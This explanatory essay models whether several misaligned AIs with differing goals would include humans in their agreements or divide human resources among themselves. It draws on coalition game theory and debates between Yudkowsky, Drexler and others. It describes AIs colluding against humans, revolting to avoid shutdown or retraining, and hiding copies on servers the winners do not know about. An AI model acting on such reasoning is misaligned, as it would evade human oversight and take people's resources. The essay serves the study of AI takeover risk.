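# Would AI systems with different goals include humans in their agreements, or leave them out?

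## What it means to include or exclude humans

Much of the writing about risks from advanced AI describes a single, very capable system facing humanity. There could also be several such systems, from different companies or with different tasks, and their goals might differ. They could fight over land, energy and computing power, trade them, or agree on who gets what. People who study AI risk disagree about where such an agreement would leave humans. Some hope that AIs with conflicting goals would check one another, and that humans could rely on this rivalry. Others expect the AIs to agree among themselves to split what humans own. Both sides tend to ask whether the AIs would "include" or "exclude" humans. Those two words cover several different outcomes, so this section starts with a small case and some definitions.

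### The three-party case

Consider an example with three parties, humans (H) and two AIs (A and B) that have comparable ability and different goals. At the outset, H has the power stations, the factories and legal title to almost everything, while A and B have speed, skill and some computing power. Each party has something the others could use, and each could gain from an agreement with one or both of them. In this example, H starts with 60 units of resources, and A and B start with 20 each. These numbers aren't based on evidence and only make it easier to keep track of who ends up with what.

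Treating humans as one member is a simplification, since states and companies disagree with each other. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) expect a future of teams, each made up of a human and an AI, in which the AIs increasingly deal with each other. If A faithfully serves its owner, a deal between A and B gives that owner a say, but perhaps nobody else. H stands for humanity as a whole, so a deal doesn't include H just because it suits one company's shareholders.

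A and B are agents, meaning systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) splits agency into four properties that come in degrees: autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can change its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and generality. A and B have a high degree of all four, unlike a program that only plays Go, which has little use for a treaty.

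A goal, here, is an outcome that an agent's actions tend to bring about, whatever the agent says it wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this distinction in *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, a page of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI's early assurances that it wants people to flourish mean little unless its actions work towards that. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its developers and users want. The legal scholars Salib and Goldstein (2026) use nearly the same definition, systems "pursuing goals that humans do not desire". A misaligned AI need not be hostile to humans to conflict with them. For example, an AI that wants to prove as many theorems as possible would compete with hospitals for electricity.

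A and B may want different things because their developers gave them different directives. Training can also produce differences that no developer chose. Yudkowsky and Soares think that present methods "grow" AIs rather than specify them, so a thousand AIs could end up with a thousand slightly different odd goals. Even copies of one model can have different goals if their instructions differ. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes two Claude threads, one prompted to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. Both might be fairly content with any flight, or each might fight for its own itinerary. An outsider could not easily tell which, so different goals are weaker evidence of conflict than they seem.

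The example also raises the question of when copies of an AI count as separate AIs. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the same companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares treat any amount of cognitive machinery as "a single AI" if it does not seriously compete with itself. That rule suits the three-party case, because A could be a million copies on several continents and still count as one party as long as the copies work towards the same end.

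Dafoe and colleagues define cooperation as agents seeking ways to improve their joint welfare. This means the welfare of the agents who cooperate, so a price-fixing cartel cooperates, and so would A and B if they divided H's property between themselves. Cooperation differs from alignment, which is the effort to give an AI the goals its makers intend. Dafoe and colleagues take each agent's preferences as given and ask what the agents can do together. A coalition is a group of agents that act together under an agreement about what each does and gets.

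All of this assumes at least two AIs of similar strength. An AI far ahead of all the others has no need to make agreements with them. *The Polarity Problem* argues that one AI will probably come to dominate if the first strategic, power-seeking system gathers power quickly compared with the time until the second one appears, because it can then stop the second from catching up. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a hard call, but their best guess is that some threshold of ability exists and that one system will cross it first. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI* they compare the threshold to that of a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out at 0.98 new neutrons per neutron and explodes at 1.02. They also cite ChatGPT, which was nearly alone in its class at release, though they note that other developers later caught up. A lead of that kind therefore matters only if the leader can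 use it in time to stop the others from catching up.

If one AI is dominant, there are no coalitions to consider. The outcome between H and A depends on what A wants and what H can still do about it. The rest of the discussion assumes that neither A nor B can overpower the other.

### Four standings

An agreement that A and B reach can leave H in any of four positions.

| Standing | H's say in the agreement | What happens to H's 60 units | Example |
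|---|---|---|---|
| Party | The others need H's consent, and H can hold them to the terms | Whatever H has accepted | A shareholder with a blocking vote |
| Beneficiary | None | H gets the share that others choose to give | A pet |
| Bystander | None | H keeps them | A remote tribe |
| Target | None | The others divide them | A partitioned country |

The examples are worth testing, because each of them strains somewhere.

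If a company's charter requires a two-thirds majority for a merger, a shareholder with 40 percent of the votes is a party to any merger, because it cannot go ahead without her and a court will enforce the terms she agreed to. A shareholder with a hundred shares receives the same payment per share but cannot block anything, so on that vote he is closer to a beneficiary. The two can hardly tell their positions apart as long as the money arrives, but the difference appears when the other owners change their minds. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) formalizes this point in a model where humans value both consumption and control (the ability to correct the AI), with a weight between 0 and 1 on control. The greater the weight, the more consumption it takes to make up for losing control.

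Cats are the usual example of a beneficiary. Humans give them food, company and often medical care, but humans also decide what cats get. *Cooperation with and between AGIs*, a 2022 blog post, uses them as a warning too, since humans coordinate to have cats spayed and cats have no influence on the practice. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly human range or more.) Yudkowsky and Soares add that the laws protecting pets follow human values and taste. Dodos did not appeal to people in a way that led to similar protection.

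A remote tribe stays a bystander as long as nobody wants what it has, or taking it isn't worth the effort. That can change without the tribe doing anything. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, two industrial nations that hate each other arrive in a tribe's territory looking for resources, and the tribe hopes in vain to play one against the other. A group can also stop being a bystander when nobody wants what it has. The 2022 blog post gives the example of the Amish, a religious community that keeps apart from much of modern life. They thrive in North America but could not keep their culture going in Europe, and even in America some of their communities are in dispute with governments over bright orange safety triangles for their buggies. The same post points out that AIs give off waste heat, and that a large enough population of them would warm the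 Earth until biological life had trouble. This could happen even if A and B wanted none of H's 60 units. They would in effect be dividing up the atmosphere as a place to dump heat, and H would go from bystander to target even though nobody had decided to make it one.

Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795. The Polish parliament ratified the first partition in 1773, with foreign troops in Warsaw, but the three powers could have gone ahead without its consent. Poland also could not hold them to the borders they had just agreed, as the later partitions showed. A signatory is a real party to an agreement only if the others need its consent and it has some way of enforcing the terms.

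H can have more than one standing in the same agreement. If A and B take all 60 units and hand back 10, H is a beneficiary of the 10 and the target for the other 50, and its loss is visible only by comparison with what it held before. But humans could also gain from a deal they had no say in. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a hope, which they do not share, that if one AI in ten were good, the good ones might strike a deal that gave humans a tenth of the universe, which is vastly more than humans own now.

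"Excluded" means only that H is not a party to the agreement. H may still be a beneficiary, a bystander or a target, with outcomes ranging from great comfort to ruin. Writers on AI coalitions often argue that humans would be excluded and then assume that they would be ruined. In *AGI Ruin*, for example, an essay hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky writes that with twenty superintelligences and humanity, the natural equilibrium is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". One reason he gives is that humans cannot reason reliably about the code of such systems. If he is right, H cannot be a party to that kind of agreement, but H loses its 60 units only if A and B also gain more by taking them than by leaving them alone, and neither cares enough to object. Yudkowsky and Soares do make this further claim on the companion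 site, where they argue that two AIs settling what belongs to whom have no need to decree that most of the Earth belongs to humans if humans could not put up much of a fight. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* starts from a similar definition of misalignment but reaches a different conclusion. Its likely outcomes include cooperating with humans, which could make H a party, and purposely avoiding them, which would leave H a bystander.

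### Two intuitions and what decides between them

One intuition is that AIs with different goals have no reason to side with each other, since if A's goals are foreign to H's, they are probably foreign to B's as well. The engineer Eric Drexler recalls in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him around 1990 to publish a version of this idea, in which AIs that nobody trusts keep one another honest. Drexler argues that collusion is harder when there are more actors, when they are more diverse, when the channels between them are narrower, and when a single defector can ruin the scheme. Hector Zenil and colleagues make a similar recommendation in work that King's College London presented in *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026). They gave AI systems different roles, some putting human welfare first, some the environment and some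 nothing in particular, and used provocative questions to try to push them towards extreme positions. Open-source models were easier to sway and produced a wider range of views, which the researchers count as resilience. This is weak evidence about the three-party case, because the models were answering questions and had nothing to divide. Drexler's argument also fits that case poorly, because A and B are only two actors, and if they can talk freely and deal with each other repeatedly, they meet several of his conditions for easy collusion. His argument is more useful as advice on how to build AI systems than as a prediction of what A and B would do.

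The opposing intuition is that strong agents settle at the expense of weak ones, whatever they think of each other. *A Common-Sense Case* gives the examples of oligarchs who fear one another but exploit the same population, and rival colonial powers that both enslave the people they find. The strong talk to each other faster and more often than they talk to the weak, so each round of bargaining moves the terms in their favour. Dafoe and colleagues argue more abstractly that situations of pure conflict almost vanish once there are three players, because the third usually gives some pair a chance to cooperate, "if only against the third player". Even if A and B are rivals for every unit that either holds, they could still gain H's 60 together. But the same reasoning gives A and H grounds to combine against B. A commenter on *A Common-Sense Case* objects that colonial powers mostly fought each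 other while tribes picked sides, with very different results for different tribes. People also dispute whether the division would be between AIs and humans. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* expects something between the two extremes, but is unsure which is nearer the truth.

Four factors matter most in determining whether A and B include H. The obvious one is power, which covers what H can do to A and B if they leave it out, and whether A or B needs H to prevail over the other. Legal ownership is a poor measure of power. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city where mice legally own most of the property and make all the big decisions, and they predict, reasonably, that the humans there will soon hold the real power. But the comparison assumes that the gap between AIs and humans is as wide as the gap between humans and mice, and H is not yet in the mice's position if it can still cut the electricity.

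A and B may also gain from trading with H, if H can supply something they could not get elsewhere with fewer resources. Competition between A and B for H's help has only a limited effect on these gains. In the model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, competition among AIs determines what humans receive for cooperating, but the value of that cooperation goes to zero as the AIs stop depending on humans, however many AIs there are.

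The outcome also depends heavily on who can make binding agreements, meaning ones that the members cannot profitably break later because of law, force or their own design. If A and B cannot trust each other to keep a bargain, splitting H's property may be worth little to either, since the stronger could later take the other's share. If A and B can bind themselves and H cannot, they decide what H gets.

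The remaining factor is whether any AI cares about humans. Even if H had no power, nothing to sell and no way to sign an agreement, it could keep its 60 units, or receive more, if A wanted that enough to insist on it when bargaining with B. H would then depend on A keeping its goals and remaining able to bargain for them.

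## When a coalition keeps its weakest member

If neither A nor B cares about humans, H can stay in their agreement only if at least one of them is better off with H in it. Either might want H for the sake of power, since a weak party may decide which of two strong ones prevails. Game theorists and political scientists have worked on this problem since the 1940s and have developed several methods for it. These methods give different answers about H even when the numbers are the same, and much of the difference depends on whether the parties can trust each other to keep a deal.

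Suppose H has a power of 1.2, B has 4 and A has 5. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones. Power means whatever counts in a contest over resources, such as weapons, computing capacity or control of the electricity supply. It is separate from the 60, 20 and 20 units that the three own at the outset, and those 100 units are the prize. A coalition wins if it has more than half of the total power of 10.2, so more than 5.1. A falls just short alone, but any two of the three have enough, since B and H have 5.2, A and H have 6.2, and A and B have 9.

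### The smallest coalition that wins

The political scientist William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that coalitions grow only until they are large enough to win. As Gianluca Damiani (2026) reconstructs it in *Looking for a "Genuine Science of Politics"*, the argument assumes a zero-sum game, in which the winners gain exactly what the losers lose. It also assumes that members can pay one another to join and that everyone is rational and perfectly informed. Under these conditions, Riker claims, "only minimum winning coalitions occur". An extra member would want a share of the winnings and leave one fewer party to take them from. A coalition of everybody has nobody to take from, so Riker gives it a value of zero.

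In the example, B and H form the smallest winning coalition, and A, the strongest party, becomes the target. The next smallest is A with H, so H belongs to the two smallest winning coalitions, while A and B together have the most power beyond what they need to win. Riker calls a member in H's position "uniquely favored". H could also get good terms. In the three-player game of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose theory Riker built on, the two winners divide the gains equally. H could then ask B for 50 of the 100 units despite having less than an eighth of the power.

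Riker's best illustration is the American presidential election that the House of Representatives decided in 1825. Each of the 24 states had one vote. In Riker's count, as Damiani reports it, John Quincy Adams had nine states shortly before the decision, Andrew Jackson seven, and William Crawford and Henry Clay four each. Clay was no longer eligible, but his four states gave Adams exactly the 13 he needed. Jackson, who had won the most electoral votes, got nothing, and Clay became Secretary of State. The size principle also has some support outside legislatures. Chicago Policy Review's *How Should We Understand Alliance Formation in a Multilateral World?* summarizes a study that found it holds in military alliances, which have no formal voting rules and so resemble the three-party case more closely.

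The principle is weaker than it looks, though. Riker argued for it mostly in words, and Damiani points out that his proof is not general. The principle is also hard to refute, because one can explain any oversized coalition by saying its members were unsure how much support they needed.

That uncertainty matters a lot for H. B and H beat A by only 5.2 to 5, so they lose if H's real power turns out to be 0.9. A and B beat H by 9 to 1.2, and no plausible measurement error would change that result. Riker expected players with poor information to build coalitions larger than the minimum. In his example, two blocs of 48 votes compete for five independents, and each bloc needs three of them but does better to make offers to four or five. An AI that wants a safety margin would prefer the other AI to H as a partner, so the theory favours H much less under realistic conditions than under perfect information.

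B might also break its promise after the victory. In Riker's model, winners hand over what they promised, and losers stay in the political system because he assumes that no decision is so bad for them that they would rather leave. But once B and H have beaten A, B has 4 and H has 1.2, and nothing in the example makes B hand over 50 units.

### Voting power and weight

A different way to look at H's position is to ask how often its support would decide the result. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a measure of this in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). The members join a coalition one at a time, in some order, and the member whose arrival turns it from losing to winning is pivotal for that order. A member's power index is the fraction of all possible orders in which it is pivotal:

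index of i = (number of orders in which i is pivotal) / n!

where n is the number of members and n! the number of orders. Three parties can line up in six ways. Since no party wins alone and any two win, whoever comes second is always pivotal, and each party comes second in two of the six orders. H therefore has an index of one third, the same as A, with 12 percent of the weight. Riker read the measure in a way that suits his own theory. In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964) he describes it as a participant's chance of being the last member added to a minimal winning coalition.

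The same measure can also drop abruptly to zero. If H has 0.9 instead of 1.2, the total is 9.9 and A's 5 is more than half, so A is pivotal in every order and H in none. An online tutorial, *The Shapley-Shubik power index for weighted voting games*, gives the real example of Luxembourg, which had one of the 17 votes (5.9 percent) in an early European council but no voting power. A proposal needed 12 votes, so Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other members in favor had exactly 11. That could never happen, because the other five members had four or two votes each and any group of them had an even total.

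Shapley and Shubik wanted to help people design legislatures, where rules determine who votes and the losers accept the count. They also treated every order as equally likely, which is reasonable if nothing is known about the members. That is less reasonable here, because A and B can exchange proposals much faster than H can read them. If the two AIs always reach each other first, H always comes last and its index is zero, even though its weight hasn't changed.

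Shapley and Shubik had doubts about cases like this one. In a note on companies with two equally large shareholders, they observe that the small shareholders have more power per share than the large ones, and they suggest that this is "highly unstable". They do not work out how it would break down, which requires a theory in which the members can change who belongs to the group.

### When winners can expel one another

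Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin developed a theory of how coalitions form in juntas and other regimes where no court enforces political bargains. It first appeared as *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), then in a journal as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, any group with enough power can permanently expel the others and divide the resources among its members. Those who remain then face the same problem, because some of them may have enough power to expel the rest.

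A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup is both able to expel the rest and safe from being split in turn. Because this definition refers to itself, it has to be applied from the smallest case up. A single party is always self-enforcing, since nobody can expel it. Under bare majority rule, a pair is self-enforcing only if both have exactly equal power. Otherwise the stronger has more than half of the pair's power and can expel the weaker. Three parties are self-enforcing if no single party has a majority and no pair with a majority is self-enforcing. If several self-enforcing coalitions could win, the one with the least total power forms, because a member's share depends on its power relative to its partners'. This keeps Riker's idea that winners don't want more partners than they need, but adds the requirement that the winners be safe from each other.

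In the example, A and B together have 9 out of 10.2 and could expel H. But A would then have 5 of the remaining 9 and would expel B, so B foresees this and refuses. B and H could expel A, but B would then have 4 out of 5.2 and could expel H, so H refuses. A and H could expel B, but A could then expel H, so H refuses again. All three stay together because the weaker member of each pair would be the next one expelled.

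H survives here because it keeps A from having a majority over B. H is not pivotal in the three-party coalition, since A and B would still have 88 percent of the power if it left. Acemoglu and colleagues describe this general pattern, in which a coalition holds together because the smaller coalitions that could replace it would not hold together themselves.

If shares are proportional to power, A gets 49 of the 100 units, B gets 39.2 and H gets 11.8. H started with 60, so it stays in the coalition but loses about four fifths of its property. It also can't veto a deal. B has a selfish reason to defend H's membership, which is better for H than depending on B's kindness but worse than having a veto.

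Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two. The Roman alliance of Pompey, Caesar and Crassus fits this conclusion. The three men dominated Rome until Crassus died in 53 BC, and four years later the other two were at war. This is only weak evidence, because Caesar's daughter, who was married to Pompey, had died a year before Crassus, and her death had also removed a tie between them.

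### The three-party rule and its exceptions

A short derivation gives the rule for three parties. Parties A, B and H have power a, b and h, all different, with a the largest and h the smallest, and a bare majority wins.

If a > b + h, A has more than half of the total. It expels both of the others and needs nobody's help.

If a < b + h, no party wins alone. Any two parties differ in power, so the stronger member of any pair has more than half of the pair's total and would expel the weaker. No pair is therefore self-enforcing, so all three stay.

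So H stays if A is weaker than B and H together, which means H needs more power than the difference between A and B. When the AIs are close, that can be very little. With A at 5 and B at 4.99, a human bloc with a power of 0.02 is enough. But if the AIs are exactly equal, the result reverses. With A and B both at 5 and H at 1, the two AIs have 10 out of 11 and neither can expel the other afterwards, so they expel H. They would do the same if H had 4.9.

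The result also depends on how much power a coalition needs to win. Suppose it needs more than 60 percent of the power present, perhaps because defending is easier than attacking. With the original numbers, A and B can still expel H, since together they hold 88.2 percent. A would then hold 5 out of 9, or 55.6 percent, which is too little to expel B. The AIs are safe from each other, so B no longer has a reason to keep H. This holds for any threshold from 55.6 percent up to just below 88.2 percent. Above that, H stays because A and B together are too weak to expel it. A moderate advantage for defenders is therefore bad for H in this model, although people usually expect defence to help the weak.

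The following table compares the three theories on the cases so far.

| Case | Smallest winning coalition (Riker) | H's power index (Shapley and Shubik) | Who remains (Acemoglu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 1.2, B = 4, A = 5, bare majority | B and H | 1/3 | All three |
| H = 0.9, B = 4, A = 5, bare majority | A alone | 0 | A alone |
| H = 1, A = B = 5, bare majority | H with either AI | 1/3 | A and B |
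| H = 1.2, B = 4, A = 5, more than 60% needed | A and H | 1/6 | A and B |

In the two bottom rows, the AIs expel H even though it looks useful by Riker's standard and has a positive index. A party with a useful vote can still have no secure place in the coalition, because it stops being useful after the vote.

All of this assumes that agreements are not binding. If A and B can bind themselves, for example by inspecting each other's code, B no longer needs H as protection. They can agree to split the 100 units 55.6 to 44.4, which is better for both than the 49 and 39.2 they get with H in the coalition. If H could also make binding agreements, Riker's model would apply again, and H could offer B a better deal against A. The rivalry between A and B protects H only because they distrust each other, so H loses that protection if they solve that problem, even if they still want completely different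 things.

### More AIs, and more than one kind of human

Adding a third AI, C, changes H's role. Suppose A has power 3.2, B 3, C 2.8 and H 1.2, which again adds up to 10.2. No party wins alone, and no pair is self-enforcing. Every group of three is self-enforcing, because its strongest member has less power than the other two combined. The winning trio with the least power is B, C and H, with 7.0. It leaves out A, the strongest AI, and H gets 17 of the 100 units, more than H got with two AIs. Acemoglu and colleagues also report that a ruling coalition sometimes leaves out the most powerful party, as happens here.

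H is still useful as a third member who takes only a small share, though it is no longer the only possible third member. If its power falls to 0.1, every trio that includes H has a member who could expel the other two. A, B and C can still form a self-enforcing trio, so they leave H out. With only two AIs of nearly equal strength, even a very weak H could keep its place because nobody else was there to balance them. In the general theory, when powers are close to equal and a bare majority wins, ruling coalitions have 1, 3, 7 or 15 members and so on, with each number one more than twice the previous one. More AIs give H more possible partners, but they also have more ways to form a stable group without H.

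The examples have also treated humans as one bloc, which favors them. Suppose H's power of 1.2 is instead split equally among ten human groups that don't act together, so each has 0.12. A now wins with any single partner and loses only if B and all ten groups combine against it. In the Shapley–Shubik index, A is pivotal unless it comes first or last in the ordering of the 12 parties, so it has 83 percent of the voting power. B and each human group have about 1.5 percent. Together the ten groups have 15 percent, compared with 33 percent for a united H.

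When agreements aren't binding, some humans fare worse than others. A and B need about 1 unit of human power in their coalition to keep A from dominating B. Nine groups supply 1.08, so the coalition that forms includes both AIs and nine groups but leaves out the tenth. The theory doesn't determine which group is left out, so each would have a reason to make itself more agreeable to the AIs than the other groups.

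Humans might not unite even if they would all do better that way. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by the statistician Andrew Gelman, models voters who increase their own power by forming a bloc but reduce the average voting power of the electorate. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all make it. Here the selfish choice is to cooperate with one's own bloc, so blocs form because they benefit their members. Similarly, a bloc of some humans, or of one state with its AIs, may benefit its members more than a bloc of all humanity would, even if most humans lose by it.

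### Dividing gains instead of spoils

So far the parties have divided a fixed prize, and H mattered because of what it could do in a fight. H may also matter because the parties can produce more with it than without it. Game theorists describe such a case with a function v, where v of a group is the total that its members can produce on their own. Take these values, in a new set of units:

| Group | Total it can produce |
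|---|---|
| H alone | 1 |
| A alone, or B alone | 40 |
| A with H, or B with H | 45 |
| A with B | 100 |
| All three | 103 |

The most productive arrangement includes all three, so there is no waste in keeping H. What is open is how they divide the 103.

The core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by leaving. In every division in the core, H must get at least 1, because it can produce that by itself. A and B must get at least 100 between them, because they can produce that without H, so at most 3 is left for H. In any game of this kind, a party's share in the core can't exceed what it adds to the others. This limit doesn't depend on how badly H needs the money or how much it owned before.

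The Shapley value, on which the voting index is based, instead gives each party the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining. H comes first in two of the six orders and adds 1 each time. It joins A alone in one order and B alone in another, and adds 5 each time. It comes last in the remaining two and adds 3 each time. The total is 18, so H gets an average of 3. A and B get 50 each.

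With these numbers, the Shapley value happens to give H the most that the core allows. If an AI and H could produce 50 together instead of 45, H's Shapley value would rise to about 4.7. A and B would then get 98.3 between them, and they could do better by leaving H out and splitting the 100 they can produce together. The Shapley value gives H credit for partnerships that A and B will not form once they can work with each other. Damiani notes that the Shapley value is a fair solution but largely ignores the players' strategic choices. It is a reasonable measure of what H deserves for its contribution, but the core is a better guide to what H can get if the AIs bargain hard.

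Three out of 103 is a small share, but it's three times what H could produce alone. Similarly, if AI made the economy grow enough, humans could receive a tiny fraction of it and still be richer than before. The danger is that H's 3 could shrink. If H adds only 1 to any group it joins, the core and the Shapley value both give it exactly 1, the amount it could produce alone. And H keeps that 1 only as long as the AIs don't take the land and energy it uses to produce it. The function v describes what each group can do if the others leave it alone, so it can't show that the AIs would leave H alone.

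The core also helps explain why the contest over a fixed prize is unsettled. Suppose agreements bind and any two parties can take all 100 units. A division is then stable only if each pair gets at least 100 between them, which adds up to at least 300 across the three pairs. But that sum counts each party twice, so it can't exceed 200. The core is therefore empty, and whatever the division, some pair can do better by making its own agreement. If A and B agree on 50 each, H can offer B 60 and keep 40. A can then offer H 50, and so on. H benefits from this instability if it can keep making offers, but loses if A and B can end the bargaining while they have a deal that excludes it.

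### How well the assumptions fit AIs

The argument that all three stay together assumes that everyone knows how much power the others have and that those amounts stay the same. Both assumptions are doubtful for AIs. If A and B each grow by a quarter while H stands still, A has 6.25 and B has 5. A now has more than B and H combined, who have 6.2, so it wins alone. H's protection depended on the absolute gap between A and B, which grows when they both grow, even if their relative strength stays the same. A could accept the three-party agreement today and wait until it is strong enough to win alone.

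AIs may also be able to transfer power to each other. Suppose A gives B 0.5 of its power, for instance as chips, so that both have 4.5. Together they can expel H, and because they are equals, neither can expel the other afterwards. Each then gets 50 units, up from 49 for A and 39.2 for B. A takes little risk, because the transfer does not give B a majority. Exact equality would be hard to achieve or check in practice, but if winning requires even slightly more than half of the power present, the AIs only need to be close to equal. A power gap between A and B therefore protects H less than it seems to, at least where computing capacity is easy to move.

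The theory is also harder to apply to AIs that can be copied. Two copies of one AI with conflicting instructions could be the equal pair that the theory treats as an exception, if they run on the same amount of hardware. An AI could also leave copies of itself on servers that the winners don't know about, which undermines the assumption that expelled members never return.

That assumption also affects B's reason to protect H, which is that B would be helpless against A once H had gone. If H instead kept its 1.2 after losing its share, B might expect to call on it again when A attacked, and so might see no need to keep giving it a share in the meantime. H could ask for a large share in return for its help then, but until then it would be a bystander or a target. Under this theory, H is safest if exclusion would permanently destroy its power, which is also when exclusion would harm it most.

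Another questionable assumption is that the stronger side always wins. *Defect or Cooperate* (2018), an online essay, instead gives each side a probability of winning. In its example, ten AIs each have a tenth of the resources, and one of them wants to fill the universe with paperclips. If that AI tries to take everything, it succeeds with probability F and otherwise ends up with nothing. If it cooperates, it keeps its tenth with probability G, the chance that none of the others succeeds in taking everything. It does better to cooperate if G is at least ten times F. When the other nine have a 99 percent chance of stopping an attempt, the essay sets F at 0.01 and G at 0.99, and cooperating is clearly better. When they have a 90 percent chance, F is 0.1 and G is 0.9, and trying to take everything is slightly better.

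The essay is about deterring a single grab and doesn't address whether humans belong to the group that deters it. It also assumes that the nine would stay together after destroying the tenth, which is the problem that Acemoglu and colleagues set out to solve. Its use of odds still helps show how strong B's reason for keeping H is. B gets 39.2 units with H in the coalition. It would get 44.4 in a pair with A if the pair lasted, and nothing if A then expelled it. On average, B does better by dropping H only if the chance of being expelled is below 11.8 percent, which is exactly H's share of total power. B therefore keeps H as protection against A, and will drop H if it comes to think that A is trustworthy enough, or too weak to be sure of winning.

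B may not even need the insurance if each side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the power involved. A would then have a 55.6 percent chance of taking everything from B once H had gone. An agreement would give A 55.6 units for certain, so A would do better with the agreement if fighting caused any damage, and B would have little to fear. The same calculation applies to an attack on H. A and B would have an 88.2 percent chance of taking all 100 units, but they already get 88.2 units with H in the coalition. H would then keep its place because A and B would lose more than they gained by expelling it, not because B feared A.

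## Whether the dividing line would run between AIs and humans

The models so far treat H as an amount of power and property. If H and B swapped their numbers, they would also swap their fates, and it would make no difference that one of them is human. Anyone who predicts that AIs will unite against humans because they are AIs therefore has to name some further difference between the two. The usual case has three premises:

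1. Humans hold resources that every AI wants.
2. Humans can retrain AIs or shut them down, so all misaligned AIs face the same threat.
3. AIs gain more from dealing with each other than from dealing with humans.

If all three conditions hold, A and B have something to take, a reason to hurry and a better partner than H, even if they don't like each other or want the same things.

### The shared-threat argument

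In the three-party case, H has 60 of the 100 units, and A and B have 20 each. If A and B take H's units and split them evenly, each gains 30. If A and H combine against B, they gain only 10 each. H is the best target because it is the richest, and humans currently own nearly everything. But the best target would change if ordinary trade left H with 20 units and the AIs with 40 each. A would then gain 20 by helping H rob B, and only 10 by helping B rob H.

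*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* makes the same point as Riker, that every unnecessary partner is one more to share with. That gives A a reason to want few partners, but not to prefer B to H.

The second premise is stronger. Suppose A values being in control at 1 and being shut down at 0, and values B being in control at −*u*. If the two AIs overthrow humanity and then toss a coin for everything, A can expect

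½ × 1 + ½ × (−*u*) = (1 − *u*)/2

which is better than being shut down for any *u* below 1. A would refuse only if B's victory were at least as bad for A as its own victory would be good. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants as few as possible would be such a pair. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants theorems would not, because the theorem-prover gets nothing in a universe full of paperclips and also gets nothing if it is switched off. Yudkowsky grants that exact opposites might refuse to cooperate, but he thinks developers have far too little control over an AI's goals to build such a pair.

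However, the calculation compares a revolt only with a shutdown of both AIs. H could also keep A and shut down B. A and B share a threat if humans retrain every misaligned AI they find. But if humans promise to spare an AI that reports another, A may do better by reporting B, provided it believes the promise. So the second premise depends on human policy as well as human power.

Yudkowsky has also described a threat that humans would pose even if they could no longer switch the AIs off. In an exchange with Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, he argued that humans could build further superintelligences, which would compete with the existing ones for resources. D'Angelo answered that stopping humans from doing this would be much easier than exterminating them. He is probably right, but the AIs might still act together to stop them. A and B could agree to seize the chip factories and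 leave everything else alone, and that agreement would still be directed against H.

The third premise is doubtful at first. A and B both have speed and skill, while H has the power stations, the factories and people who can repair them. Parties usually gain most from trading with someone who has what they lack, so each AI might initially gain more from H than from the other AI. The earlier example, in which A and B could produce 100 together but only 45 with H, assumed the third premise. The premise becomes more plausible as AIs learn to run the physical economy, and the speed at which they can negotiate with each other also makes it more plausible.

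The second and third premises are also hard to satisfy together. H is dangerous to the AIs largely because it controls electricity and chips. That control also makes it useful to them, so losing it would make H both less dangerous and less useful. Both premises could still hold for a while, for example if robots ran the power stations but humans still had missiles that could destroy the stations. A and B would then have their best reason to unite against H, because it would be dangerous without being useful.

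### Swapping H and B

Drexler's argument that rival AIs could keep one another honest led to a long public debate in 2022, in which Yudkowsky took part. One participant rejected the idea that AIs would naturally form a coalition against humans, arguing that an AI would see both humans and a second AI as agents with goals different from its own. Without further assumptions about how AIs differ from humans, the first AI would be as likely to join humans against the second AI as to join the second AI against humans.

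If all three pairs are equally likely, H is the victim in only one case in three. The objection looks even stronger with twenty AIs. If each tossed a coin to choose between two camps, the chance that all twenty would end up opposite humanity would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Real AIs would not choose independently, because they would look at what the others were doing, and a common cause such as the threat of a shutdown could push them all the same way. The dispute is about whether there is such a cause.

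The critic's model is less comforting for humans than the symmetry suggests. Every coalition in it is temporary, and a member that becomes strong enough to overpower its partners will do so, until one agent has everything. H would therefore have to win twice, first as part of a pair and then against its partner. The earlier powers were 1.2 for H, 4 for B and 5 for A. If any pair beats the third party, and each partner's chance in the final fight equals its share of the pair's power, H would beat B 23 percent of the time and A 19 percent of the time. If the three possible pairs are also equally likely to form, H's chance of being the last one left is about 14 percent.

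Yudkowsky bases his argument on the AIs' abilities rather than their goals. If twenty agents much smarter than humans can all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, he finds it presumptuous to think that humans could get them to betray each other. The agents don't need similar goals, because they have something to gain from avoiding a fight unless their goals are exact opposites. They only need to predict whether the others will keep their side of the bargain. He thinks they could do this by modelling each other's reasoning but that humans could not, a point he also makes in *AGI Ruin*. If humans did understand AIs that well, he argues, they could bargain with a single AI or build one they knew would cooperate, and wouldn't need to set several against each other.

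This dilemma holds only if allies must be able to predict each other's thinking. But people have long made alliances with others whose minds they couldn't read, by exchanging hostages, paying in instalments or keeping their weapons. H could do the same with A as long as H had something to withhold. The critic also argued that if AIs understood each other so much better than humans could, humans would probably have too little power left to matter as partners anyway.

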